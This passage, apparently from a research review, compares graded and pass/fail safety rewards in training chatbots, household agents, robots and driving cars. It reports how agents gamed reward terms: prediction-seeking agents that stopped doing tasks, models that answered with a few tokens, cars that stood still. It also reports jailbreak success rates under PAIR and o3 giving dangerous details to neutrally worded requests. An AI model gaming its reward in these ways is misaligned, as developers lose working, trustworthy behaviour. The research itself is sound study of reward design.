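Three methods that other researchers had designed to recover the lost signal didn't help. On Qwen3-8B, they left an average error of 16.1% to 16.5% across three tests of harmful replies and one of over-refusal, compared with 15.5% for ordinary group-normalised training. Chen and colleagues' own method reached 1.9%. It keeps only the replies whose advantages differ most within each group and rewards them with graded scores. It also trains the model to reproduce a written safe reply for each harmful prompt, so the model has a safe example to learn from even if every sampled reply is unsafe. Without the safe replies, the method still reached 4.7%, so they account for only a small part of the improvement.

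### What a graded score adds

Graded scores rarely tie, so few groups of replies lack a signal. *SafeMCP* (2026), which trains a safeguard for AI agents, attributes the poorer results of the weaker version of its system to missing signal. That version used a sparse reward, which kept the harm score at 0.19 but lowered the score on benign tasks from 0.69 to 0.59. But a graded signal can be misleading, because advantages compare replies only with one another.

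In a group of two D replies and two E replies to the question about locked cars, all four have a reward of zero under the gate, so the group has no effect on training. Under the product rule, each D reply has a reward of 0.36 and an advantage of +1, and each E reply has a reward of 0.05 and an advantage of −1. Training makes D more likely, although it is a violation, because it is milder than E. The layered reward gives the same advantages. Its rule that every violation ranks below every permitted reply has no effect in a group without a permitted reply.

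Adding one refusal to the group separates the two rules.

| Reply | Advantage under the product | Advantage under the layered reward |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | −0.58 | +1.83 |
| D: mild violation (each of two) | +1.21 | 0 |
| E: severe violation (each of two) | −0.93 | −0.91 |

Reinforcing D can be useful if the chatbot would otherwise keep writing E, because moving toward milder replies may lead it to produce permitted ones. The layered reward then ranks those replies above D, but the product still ranks D above a refusal, so the chatbot may stop at mild violations.

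Meaningless differences in score can affect training as strongly as meaningful ones. If a scorer gives four harmless replies 0.02, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.03, and the reward is minus the score, the advantages are +1, −1, +1 and −1. SafeAtlas's annotators barely agreed with the order of scores that close together. Random errors like these cancel over many groups, but they slow training down. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the variance of the update can grow in inverse proportion to the variance of the rewards, so halving the standard deviation of the scores can make the update's variance four times larger. Consistent errors don't cancel. If the scorer always rates longer replies 0.01 higher, a group of harmless replies trains the chatbot to be brief as strongly as a group of mild and severe violations trains it to avoid the severe ones.

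Normalisation can also enlarge differences that a saturated scorer has made very small. If D and E have violation probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997, a group containing two copies of each again produces advantages of +1 and −1. In a group containing one copy of each of the five replies, where A, B and C each have a probability of 0.007, D and E get nearly equal advantages of −1.22 and −1.23. The model can therefore learn that D is better than E only from groups in which every reply is a violation.

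### The Dark Room study

A small graded reward can take over training completely, as Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, demonstrated with agents that do simulated household tasks by reading and writing text. An agent received 10 for finishing the task and 0 for failing. At each step, it also predicted what it would observe next and received a small reward for improving on its previous prediction:

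$$r_t = \lambda(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}),$$

where $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Over a whole episode these rewards add up to at most 0.1, which looks negligible next to 10.

All eleven runs that used this reward with ordinary group normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost nothing. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in a dark room.

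The collapse starts in groups where every attempt fails. The task reward is then the same for all attempts, and only the prediction reward differs. If $s_i$ is the unscaled prediction reward and nothing else varies, the advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda\bar s}{\lambda\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s},$$

so $\lambda$ cancels. The agent learns to seek predictable situations, fails more often, and produces more groups in which only prediction counts. Wang tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.1, and all of them led to collapse. The normalisation pooled up to 200 separate steps in each group, which let advantages reach 5 to 9 in size. Without the division they were about 0.1.

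The table gives success rates for a model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over the last six checks during training.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No prediction reward, ordinary normalisation | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, ordinary normalisation | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No prediction reward, no division | 52.6% |
| Prediction reward, groups with only failures dropped | 39.6% |
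| Prediction reward phased out early | 40.1% |
| Random noise in place of the prediction reward | 23.4% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, but the prediction reward then contributed nothing. When Wang removed the division only after a collapse, the agent still failed every test. Most of these versions had only one run, so differences of a few points mean little. But the collapse to a success rate of about 1% or less recurred at three model sizes and in a simulated online shop.

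The cancellation applies to harm scores. Suppose the reward is helpfulness minus 0.01 times harm. In a group of equally helpful replies, differences in harm determine every advantage, and the advantages are the same whether the coefficient is 0.01 or 10. A developer therefore can't rely on a small coefficient to limit the influence of a graded harm term.

The collapse applies less directly here, because predicting well had little to do with finishing the task, while a milder violation is less harmful. The closest risk for a chatbot is that it lowers its harm score by writing empty or evasive replies. The random-noise version is also relevant to imperfect scorers, because the agents' success rate fell by half even though they couldn't exploit the noise and didn't collapse.

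### Phantom advantages

*The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) studied a similar failure in a model that solved school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, minus a length penalty of up to 0.3. If all the answers in a group are wrong, the shortest has the highest reward, so training promotes giving up quickly. Yu calls the resulting advantages "phantom" because they contain no information about correctness.

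The experiment compared keeping all groups, dropping groups whose total rewards were equal, and dropping groups whose answers were all correct or all wrong. Yu also ran each version without dividing by the standard deviation. Accuracy before training was about 71.5%.

| Groups dropped | Accuracy with ordinary normalisation | Accuracy without the division |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Equal total rewards | 4.0% | 74.7% |
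| All correct or all wrong | 75.4% | 73.8% |

In the collapsed runs, answers shrank to between 3 and 18 tokens (words or pieces of words). Dropping groups with equal rewards didn't help, because the length penalty made the rewards in nearly every group unequal. That filter removed about 2 of 32 groups per batch while training was still healthy, compared with 16 to 24 for the filter on correctness. In a widely used training program, switching the one setting that chooses between these filters raised final accuracy from 16.0% to 76.3%.

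In Yu's example, rewards in a group of wrong answers might run from −0.30 to −0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation turns them into advantages of up to about 1.4 in size. Without the division, the advantages stay within about 0.12, while those in a group of right and wrong answers reach about 0.7, so the signal separating right from wrong is roughly six times stronger than the signal among wrong answers.

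The accuracies with ordinary normalisation are averages of four runs, but those without the division each come from one run, and training lasted only 40 steps. A larger model on harder problems showed the same pattern. Two other rewards, one favouring long wrong answers and the other favouring wrong answers in the correct format, caused no collapse, though each was tested in a single run. The danger may be greatest when the easiest way to raise the reward also destroys the answer, as extreme brevity does.

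For harm scores, the equivalent filter would drop groups whose replies all have the same pass/fail label. It would remove the harmless group whose scores differ only by noise, and the group of two Ds and two Es, so training would no longer reinforce a violation for being mild. But it would also remove groups of B and C, which teach the chatbot to prefer B and keep a safety margin. At a violation rate of 1%, the filter would remove 92% of groups of eight replies.

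### Keeping differences at their original size

Removing the division is a less drastic choice for harm scores because it keeps every comparison but leaves small differences small. The table shows what happens to the product reward in groups with two replies of each kind, where the harmless replies have a helpfulness of 0.6.

| Group | Advantages after division | Advantages without division |
|---|---|---|
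| B and E | ±1 | ±0.245 |
| D and E | ±1 | ±0.155 |
| B and C | ±1 | ±0.05 |
| Harmless replies scored 0.02 and 0.03 | ±1 | ±0.003 |

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) supports removing the division for learned reward models, whose scores are often noisy and close together. Removing it improved both the quality and the variety of the chatbot's writing, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and free of noise.

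D still has a positive advantage when it appears only with E. To remove that as well, a developer could combine the layered reward with a fixed reference of zero, so that D's advantage is always −0.6 and E's is always −0.95. This uses the idea behind Nie and colleagues' fix, but none of these studies tests it with harm scores.

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that the division adjusts the size of each training step to suit the prompt. The division can also keep a weak part of the reward from disappearing. *GDPO* (2026) trained models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for correct format. Without the division, the share of outputs in the correct format fell from 76% to zero. A model could fail to learn a small harm penalty in the same way. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately, which raised the correct-format share to 81%. However, a similar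 method in Wang's experiments left success at 31%, below the 49.5% achieved without any prediction reward.

A steep graded penalty can cause the opposite problem by obscuring the rest of the reward. *ABot-N1* (2026), a robot navigation system, uses a penalty that rises exponentially as the robot nears ground it can't cross. Its developers sort training episodes into safe, critical and dangerous zones and control how many come from each, so that variation in the penalty doesn't mask the reward for reaching the target.

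### Scoring each sentence

In the usual form of group-normalised training, every token in a reply has the same advantage. If only the last of reply E's four sentences is harmful, training still penalises all four equally. Scoring each sentence separately can target the harmful sentence more precisely.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to avoid toxic language, using prompts that tend to produce offensive text. One version received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus Perspective's toxicity score for the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the text's toxicity score before that sentence minus its score after it. If reply E's scores after its four sentences were 0, 0, 0 and 0.95, the sentence rewards would be 0, 0, 0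 and −0.95.

These sentence rewards add up to the negative of the final toxicity score, plus a constant. Both versions therefore use the same graded information, so comparing them isolates the effect of reward timing unusually well.

| Version | Toxicity | Perplexity (lower suggests more fluent text) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| One reward for the whole text | 0.130 | 11.75 |
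| A reward for each sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Toxicity here is the highest score among four outputs, averaged over prompts. Sentence rewards reduced it by more than half while barely affecting fluency, and they needed fewer training steps but more calls to the scorer. The texts were at most 48 tokens long. Perspective supplied both the reward and the final measurement, so some of the improvement may reflect learning to score well on Perspective. The experiment had no pass/fail version, so it doesn't show whether grading helped.

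Later work has mostly extended the idea beyond toxicity. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) reports that a sentence-level scorer beat a whole-reply scorer by 2.7% on a test of general preferences. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Robust Critics*, train scorers that assign credit to single tokens as well as whole replies, and use them to select safer replies from a frozen language model. *Text Detoxification* (2025) applied group-normalised training to toxicity, but combined a toxicity classifier and a measure of preserved meaning into one reward for each output.

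The lack of detailed labels is a major obstacle. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that most preference data compare complete replies, so researchers have to estimate each token's contribution. Robotics researchers face a similar task when they have labels only for whole episodes and must infer which steps were unsafe.

Group normalisation adds a further risk for sentence-level harm scores. Wu and colleagues' sentence reward has the same form as Wang's prediction reward, since both are based on the change in a score from one step to the next. Wu and colleagues trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which compares an action's results with a learned estimate of future reward and doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation. Wang's agents also avoided collapse under PPO. If a developer used sentence-level harm scores in group-normalised training, and pooled the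 sentences as Wang pooled steps, very small changes in the score could produce full-size updates to the model.

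## Choosing the cost for a robot or a driving agent

In a simulator, a violation usually means crossing a physical boundary, such as the edge of a hazard or a speed limit. The simulator tracks the robot's state at every step, so it can measure how close the robot is to the boundary or how far past it. Designers can therefore grade the cost on either side of the boundary, and the two choices have quite different effects.

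### How benchmarks define cost

In Safety-Gymnasium, the collection of robot tasks from Ji and colleagues, the speed limit is pass/fail. The cost at each step is 1 if the robot's speed is above the limit and 0 otherwise. The limit for the four-legged Ant robot is 2.62 metres per second, so speeds of 2.63 and 5 both get a cost of 1. A task for robotic hands also uses a pass/fail cost. One finger joint can turn 20 degrees to either side, and the cost is 1 at every step in which it is turned more than 10 degrees.

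Ji and colleagues nevertheless criticise an older collection, Safety Gym, for reducing every cost to 0 or 1 by default. They argue that the cost of a robot knocking into a vase should depend on how fast the vase moves. They also object that a robot touching several obstacles at once can incur the same total cost as a robot touching one.

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark with eight tasks, mix the two kinds of cost.

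| Task | Violation | Cost at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Push | Touching a solid obstacle | Fixed |
| Goal, Push | Entering a round hazard area | Grows with depth |
| Goal, Push | Entering a square hazard area | Fixed |
| Circle | Leaving the arena | Fixed |
| Velocity | Exceeding the speed limit | Fixed by default, or grows with the excess |
| Height | Rising above a low ceiling | Grows with the excess |
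| Pathway | Putting a foot in a hazard area | Grows with the square of the depth |
| Lift | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | Fixed for each foot |
| Reach | Moving the arm over a hazard | Fixed |

For a round area of radius $r$, the cost is proportional to $\max(0, 1 - d/r)$, where $d$ is the robot's distance from the centre. It is zero at the edge and highest at the centre. Squaring this makes the cost of shallow intrusions very small. A foot that is a tenth of the way from the edge to the centre gets a cost of 0.01 instead of 0.1, and a foot that is halfway gets 0.25 instead of 0.5. By contrast, a robot that clips the corner of a square area gets the full cost.

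Both benchmarks usually call a policy safe if its average total cost per episode is below 25. This threshold allows very different behaviour under the two kinds of cost. In a 1,000-step episode with the pass/fail cost, the Ant can exceed the speed limit for just under 25 steps, at any speed it can reach. If the cost is instead the excess in metres per second, the Ant can run 0.02 over the limit at every step and still count as safe, because its total cost is 20.

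The same cost budget can be easier to meet in some tasks than in others. Tomilin and colleagues found that, at the easiest level, an agent trained with no regard for cost still stayed under the budget of 25 in two of eight tasks, Height and Pathway. Both tasks have graded costs, but the limits may just be loose, because the same agent exceeded the budget in the easiest Goal task, where the cost is also graded. Either way, staying under 25 in Height or Pathway is poor evidence that a safety method works.

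They also compared a fixed weight on cost with an adjustable one. Subtracting the cost from the reward kept agents within the cost limit in 88% of tasks at the easiest level, but in only 38% and 25% at the harder levels. A method that raises the weight while the cost is too high kept them within it in 88%, 100% and 100%. That method was also cautious, earning the highest reward of any safe method in only 2 of the 24 combinations of task and level, compared with 8 for a method that stayed within the limit 71% of the time. But caution doesn't have to reduce reward much. In one episode of the Goal task, an agent that ignored cost drove straight through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went around most of the hazards and reached 31.

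### The AutoCost experiments

The clearest direct comparison of cost functions is *AutoCost* (He, Zhao and Liu, 2023), which examined why robots in Safety Gym kept entering hazards even when the cost limit was zero. It used two standard algorithms, CPO (Constrained Policy Optimization) and PPO-Lagrangian. CPO chooses each policy update to keep the expected cost within the limit, while PPO-Lagrangian uses the adjustable weight on cost described earlier.

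CPO and PPO-Lagrangian both brought the average cost down to about 0.5 when that was the limit, but neither reached zero when the limit was zero. He and colleagues first tried setting the limit below zero. At −1, CPO stopped committing violations but earned much less reward, because no policy could satisfy the limit and so CPO optimized only for lower cost. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as before.

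They then changed the cost itself. Their first design charges the robot for getting closer to the nearest hazard:

$$c_t = \max(d_{t-1} - d_t,\ 0),$$

where $d_t$ is the distance to the hazard at step $t$. The table gives the results of this and the other designs.

| Cost | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym's own cost | Still violated | Still violated |
| Distance moved towards the hazard | Zero violations quickly, low reward | Near zero, good reward |
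| 1 for any step towards the hazard, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very low reward | Near zero, very low reward |
| Change in distance, which can be negative | Still violated | Still violated |
| Safety Gym's own cost plus a learned cost | Zero violations | Zero violations |
| Learned cost alone | Fewer violations, not zero | Fewer violations, not zero |

The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of grading. Both costs arrive at every step and depend on movement towards a hazard, but one is graded and the other is pass/fail. With PPO-Lagrangian, both led to almost no violations, but only the graded cost let the robot do its job. Under the pass/fail version, moving a millimetre closer to a hazard incurs the same cost as lunging towards it, so almost any route to the goal accumulates a high cost. The comparison is imperfect because the pass/fail formula also assigns a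 cost of 1 when the distance stays the same, so a robot standing still incurs the full cost.

The cost that could go negative failed for a reason that simple addition makes clear. Apart from the small discount that training applies to later steps, the costs over an episode of $T$ steps add up to

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (d_{t-1} - d_t) = d_0 - d_T.$$

The total cost depends only on the robot's distance from the nearest hazard at the start and at the end, because the costs in between cancel. A robot that starts a metre from a hazard, drives through it and finishes a metre away has a total cost of zero. The same safety compensation affects chatbots trained with negative costs.

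The approach cost has the opposite fault. It charges a robot for moving from ten metres to nine, where there is no danger. He and colleagues therefore searched for a better cost automatically. Each candidate was a tiny neural network with 41 adjustable numbers, which read only the robot's hazard sensors and could not output a negative cost. The search

1. created 50 random candidates;
2. added each candidate's output to the original cost and trained robots on the sum with both algorithms;
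3. kept the tenth of the candidates whose robots violated least, or, once enough candidates had reached zero violations, those with the highest reward;
4. altered the survivors at random to produce the next generation.

The winning cost is concentrated just outside the hazard, where grading closeness matters, and is low elsewhere. The search used one task, in which a simple robot drives to goals among hazard areas, so zero violations on that task were expected. The same cost also brought both algorithms to zero violations with solid pillars in place of hazard areas, with a box to push and with a wheeled car, which are better tests because the search did not use them. Rewards were somewhat lower than with the original cost.

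The learned cost worked less well on a four-legged robot called Doggo. PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, but CPO never learned to do the task, with or without the learned cost. A hand-made buffer around the hazard (the "3x margin" setting) also led to zero violations, but with much less reward than the learned cost. The buffer also required the hazard's size and exact distance, which a real robot may not have.

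Robots trained on the learned cost alone committed fewer violations than robots trained on the original cost alone, but they never stopped completely. He et al. suggest that this is because the search tested the learned cost only when it was added to the original. A designer who adds a warning zone should therefore keep the penalty for the violation itself.

The training curves also show that the true violations fell to zero, but the sum of the two costs never did. The robots kept entering the warning zone but stayed out of the hazard, so in effect the violations that the algorithms couldn't eliminate happened in the warning zone instead.

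One detail complicates the usual reading of this work as a contest between pass/fail and graded costs. The paper describes the original cost as pass/fail, but its appendix defines the cost of a hazard area as

$$c_t = \max(0,\ R - d_t),$$

where $R$ is the radius of the area and $d_t$ the distance to its centre. That is depth of intrusion, which is graded. Safety Gym's default setting would have cut it to 0 or 1, so it isn't clear which version the robots trained on. The main conclusion survives either way, because both versions are zero until the robot is inside the hazard. What helped was a cost that began before the line.

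### When the limit is zero

Grading the cost by depth inside the hazard matters less when the cost limit is zero than when it is positive. With a limit of zero and costs that can't be negative, a pass/fail cost and a depth cost both permit exactly the policies that never enter the hazard. The choice between them affects only how easily training finds such a policy. An approach cost, by contrast, also forbids some movements that break no rule.

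Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that the limit should be zero when any violation would be a catastrophe. No number of collisions with people is acceptable, they say, so using a limit of 25 confuses the requirement with a setting that helps the algorithm run. But existing algorithms handle a limit of zero badly. Methods that penalize violations produce agents that are either unsafe or too cautious, depending on the size of the penalty.

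CPO has a more specific problem. If it can't reach zero cost in one update, it ignores reward and cuts cost as much as it can. For example, a robot may face a doorway with two paths beyond it, one leading to the goal and the other crossing a hazard. While the robot still sometimes takes the hazardous path, the quickest way to lower the cost is to stop going through the door. Wagner and colleagues prove for a small example with this structure that CPO never again raises the probability of going through, so the robot doesn't learn that a safe path lies beyond.

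Their method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction, $\beta$, of the greatest possible cut in cost. If the current cost is 10 and the lowest cost reachable in that update is 8, CPO requires 8, while $\beta = 0.5$ requires at most 9. Within that limit, the update can increase reward, for instance by learning which path to take. In the idealised version, with a finite number of states and actions, the cost still falls to the lowest possible level, and for $\beta$ below 1 the reward rises to the highest level possible at that cost.

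The version that runs on real tasks has a weaker guarantee. Small enough steps reduce the cost, but they are guaranteed to improve the reward only when the two aims don't conflict. Wagner and colleagues report high safety and strong performance on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They assume training happens where violations do no damage, since the robot may still commit many while it learns.

### Signed distance and reachability

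Control engineers have another way to grade both safe and unsafe states. They define a function $\ell(s)$ that gives the signed distance from a state $s$ to the unsafe set, which contains every state that counts as a violation. The function is positive outside the set, zero on its edge and negative inside. A robot two metres from a wall has $\ell = 2$, and one that is ten centimetres inside a forbidden area has $\ell = -0.1$.

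Distance alone isn't enough, because a moving robot may be unable to stop. Reachability methods therefore calculate the smallest distance that the robot will ever have from now on if it does its best to stay safe:

$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t \ge 0} \ell(s_t).$$

If $V(s)$ is positive, the robot can still avoid the unsafe set. If it is negative, a violation is already unavoidable.

Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, so its stopping distance is $v^2/16$. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so $V$ is 5. At 24 metres per second it needs 36 metres, so $V$ is −6 and the car will hit the wall. A cost based only on distance to the wall would be the same in both cases.

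A learning algorithm can estimate $V$ step by step, because the worst moment of an episode is either now or later:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\right\},$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. (In practice, a discount factor usually goes into this equation so that the estimates settle.) The minimum takes the place of the sum in an ordinary cost. If a robot's signed distances over four steps are 3, 2, −0.5 and 4, they add up to 8.5, which looks comfortable. Their minimum is −0.5, which records the violation. A wide margin at one moment can't pay for an intrusion at another.

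Reachability also works with a pass/fail signal, by setting $\ell$ to +1 outside the unsafe set and −1 inside. The resulting value still separates states from which the car can stop in time from those where it can't. But the value is the same for a car with 5 metres to spare as for one with 2 centimetres, so a designer can't use it to require a safety margin. It also doesn't show a learner that it is getting close to a violation.

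The drawback is that exact methods need a lot of calculation, because they divide the possible states into a grid that grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for more complicated robots, but if the approximation is wrong, the guarantee of safety no longer holds.

### Cars that learn to stand still

Safety and progress conflict more in driving than in the hazard tasks, because a car that never moves almost never causes a collision. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) trained cars in the driving simulator CARLA, in a small town with 20 each of other vehicles, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles. They compared their own reward with 11 others. The table shows results for six of the 12 rewards on test routes, averaged over three training runs.

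| Reward | Average speed (km/h) | Distance (m) | Routes completed | Collisions per route | Speed at collision (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for a collision, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 0.07 | 0.3 |
| Graded: how far the scene resembles a stated goal | 0.1 | 3.6 | 0% | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| Penalty for resembling a description of danger | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0% | 0.07 | 1.5 |
| Weighted sum of speed, lane position, smoothness and collisions | 24.3 | 162 | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 |
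| Huang and colleagues' earlier reward | 14.4 | 138 | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 |
| DriveVLM-RL | 14.5 | 187 | 57% | 0.20 | 1.8 |

The car with the pass/fail reward hardly moved, because it could earn the highest possible total, zero, by standing still. Huang and colleagues call this a well-known failure of sparse penalties, but the next two rows suggest that the pass/fail form isn't the whole explanation. The rewards in those rows come from comparing camera images with sentences. They are graded and arrive at every step, but the cars trained on them stopped too. None of the three signals rewards the car for making progress, and a finer penalty for danger wouldn't have fixed that.

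DriveVLM-RL uses a graded danger score differently. One part compares an overhead picture of the scene with two sentences, one describing a clear road and the other a crash. When a detector spots a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal, a larger model looks at several camera frames and describes the risk in words, which the system again compares with the picture. The combined score runs from 0 for danger to 1 for safety. It sets a target speed, and the reward depends on how close the car is to that target:

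$$f_{\text{speed}} = 1 - \frac{|v - v_{\text{target}}|}{v_{\max}}, \qquad v_{\text{target}} = \text{score} \times v_{\max}.$$

If the top speed is 40 km/h and the score is 0.25, the target speed is 10 km/h. The reward is then 1 for driving at 10 km/h, 0.5 for driving at 30 km/h and 0.75 for standing still. On a clear road with a score of 1, the reward for standing still is 0. The reward therefore encourages the car to slow down near danger and to move otherwise. The system multiplies this reward by scores for lane position, direction and stability, and adds a large pass/fail penalty for collisions.

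The resulting cars completed the most routes, but they collided twice as often as cars trained with the earlier reward, though at a much lower average collision speed. Whether that is safer depends on how one counts collisions. The collision speed averaged 1.8 km/h but varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 3 km/h.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues removed the collision penalty. The cars averaged 0.20 collisions per test route and completed 50% of the routes, so their performance seems to have come mostly from the graded score. Training was still unsafe, with the cars hitting pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists about 476 times, compared with 556 and 608 times under two other rewards. Collisions with vehicles also still ended the episode, which acted as a hidden penalty because the car lost all the reward it could have earned afterwards.

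In four towns not used in training, DriveVLM-RL completed 6% of routes on average, compared with 14% for a reward based on smooth driving. Its collisions were again the slowest, averaging about 5 km/h, compared with 11 km/h for the smooth-driving reward.

### Grading on both sides of a hard test

RefineDrive, the driving system from Sun and colleagues, uses a layered reward. A simulator first applies a hard test to each planned trajectory. The plan passes only if it causes no collision, stays on the road and keeps a safe time to collision, meaning the time left before the car would hit something. The reward is

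$$R = 2F + (1 - 0.5F)\,S + 0.25\,F P,$$

where $F$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, $S$ is a graded safety score and $P$ is progress, both from 0 to 1. A failed plan gets between 0 and 1, and a passed plan gets between 2 and 2.75.

The safety score combines the smallest signed margin along the trajectory with the time of the first violation, so a later violation scores better than an earlier one. The four plans below illustrate the score for obstacle clearance alone. Each plan lasts four seconds, margin and time have equal weight, and the margin scale runs from −1 to +1 metre.

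| Plan | $S$ | $P$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlaps an obstacle by 0.5 m, first contact after 1 second | 0.25 | Not counted | 0.25 |
| Overlaps by 0.1 m, first contact after 3 seconds | 0.60 | Not counted | 0.60 |
| Passes at 0.2 m | 0.80 | 0.9 | 2.63 |
| Passes at 1 m | 1.00 | 0.4 | 2.60 |

The third plan beats the fourth because progress can still outweigh the safety margin once a plan has passed the test. A designer who wants a wide margin would have to give $P$ less weight or make the hard test require more distance from the obstacle.

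Sun and colleagues compared this reward with the benchmark's own aggregate score, which combines safety and progress. Before reinforcement learning, they also gave most versions of the system "correction" training. For each failed plan, the system learned to diagnose the failure and produce the nearest safe trajectory from a bank of human driving. All scores below are out of 100, and higher is better.

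| Training | No collisions at fault | Stays on the road | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 98.6 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 81.1 |
| Correction only | 98.7 | 96.4 | 95.9 | 82.0 |
| Correction, then aggregate score | 98.2 | 97.8 | 94.9 | 87.2 |
| Correction, then layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 95.9 | 87.2 |
| Layered reward without correction | 97.8 | 97.7 | 94.1 | 88.8 |

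After correction training, the layered reward improved progress as much as the aggregate score did, without losing any safety. The differences are small, and the published results don't include variation between runs. Because the aggregate score is also more than a pass/fail label, the comparison supports the layered design as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of the graded margins.

The last row shows that, without correction training, the layered reward made collisions more common than in the starting model, even though it ranks every safe plan above every unsafe one. This may be because the hard test combines three conditions, so training can increase the share of plans that pass by keeping more of them on the road, even as collisions rise. Separate limits for each condition would make such a shift easier to notice and prevent.

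### Harms with no natural distance

All of this depends on having something to measure. Huang and colleagues point out that a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road can be equally far from the car. A distance formula leaves out what the pedestrian is about to do. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Safety-Gymnasium doesn't fully cover constraints centred on people, such as those for a robot working alongside someone, and that its results may not carry over to complex real-world applications.

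When nobody can write a formula for the cost, developers can try to learn the cost from labels. *TraCeS* (2026) turns one label per episode into a cost for every step, across 12 tasks. A learned cost can be graded and dense even though the labels are neither. But its size would probably reflect the model's confidence that a step was unsafe, not the depth or severity of the violation.

The image-and-sentence score in DriveVLM-RL is another substitute for distance. It measures how closely an image matches a description of danger, so a scene that is twice as dangerous won't necessarily score twice as high.

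Text has no physical distance. A developer could imitate the approach cost by penalising every step towards a forbidden subject, but this would probably have the same fault and discourage harmless answers such as reply B, the general advice about locked cars.

A substitute for distance is also harder to check when the system produces text. He and colleagues could test hundreds of invented costs because the simulator counted the true violations separately, so the search could reject a cost that looked good but let robots into the hazard. For a chatbot, people or another scorer must count the violations, and that scorer may make the same errors as the one used in training.

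## Choosing the safety reward for a language model

The safety reward for a chatbot comes from a scorer that reads text and judges it against a written policy. The scorer may judge the user's request or the model's reply, and its result may be used alone or combined with a measure of helpfulness. Published designs usually differ in several of these respects at once, so it is hard to tell how much a graded signal contributes compared with a pass/fail one.

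### Judging the request

Refusal training, the older approach, labels each request as harmful or harmless and rewards the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) uses a simple version of this reward. The model first reasons about whether a request is safe and then answers. A program checks whether the answer matches a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't comply". Refusing a harmful request earns a fixed reward, and refusing a harmless one incurs a penalty of the same size. On harmless requests, answers that don't refuse also earn a bonus if they are more helpful than the group's average.

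The question about locked cars shows what a label on the request leaves out. The table assumes a fixed reward of 1 and a helpfulness scorer that ignores harm. It omits a separate reward for correct format.

| Reply | Reward if the request has the label "harmful" | Reward if it has the label "harmless" |
|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 1 | −1 |
| B: general advice | 0 | 0 |
| C: just short of the line | 0 | 0.38 |
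| D: mild violation | 0 | 0.69 |
| E: severe violation | 0 | 1.00 |

The model learns to refuse under one label and to write the complete guide under the other. Neither label favours B or C, the useful replies that the rule permits.

A pass/fail signal can remove most violations when the right label is obvious. Training took fewer than 200 steps. For a model with 3 billion parameters, the success rate of PAIR, an automated attack that rewrites harmful requests until one works, fell from 67.7% to 4.6%. The model also correctly handled 91.3% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 88.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, every attack succeeded less than 1% of the time, but the share of harmless look-alikes it handled correctly fell from 96.3% to 93.1%. One of the three models also lost 8.3 points on a mathematics test. However, the safety test used the same check that supplied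 the reward, and that check counted stock refusals as safe.

Requests with an unclear purpose are harder. Yuan and colleagues call them dual-use, because the same answer could help a legitimate user or a criminal. They show that o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusal training, gave dangerous technical details when the request was worded neutrally but refused to give the same details when the wording hinted at bad intent.

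### Judging the reply

OpenAI's alternative, safe-completion training, judges what the model writes. In the first stage, the model learns from examples that a reasoning model produced with the safety policy in front of it. The examples use three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without usable instructions, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the reward

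$$r = h \cdot s,$$

where $h$ is helpfulness, from 0 to 1, and $s$ is the safety score described earlier, which runs from 0 for a severe or definite violation to 1 for full compliance.

A reply can earn a high helpfulness score directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by explaining the risks and offering a safe alternative. Counting indirect help partly corrects a flaw in the product rule, which ranks the mild violation D (0.36) above the bare refusal A (0.1). A refusal that also explains how to protect a car from thieves might have a helpfulness of 0.5, and would then receive a reward of 0.5, above D's 0.36.

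OpenAI's safety scale may lower D's reward too. If the scorer rates D a definite violation, $s$ is 0 and so is D's reward. Yuan and colleagues don't report how often $s$ falls strictly between 0 and 1. If it rarely does, the product works almost like a gate.

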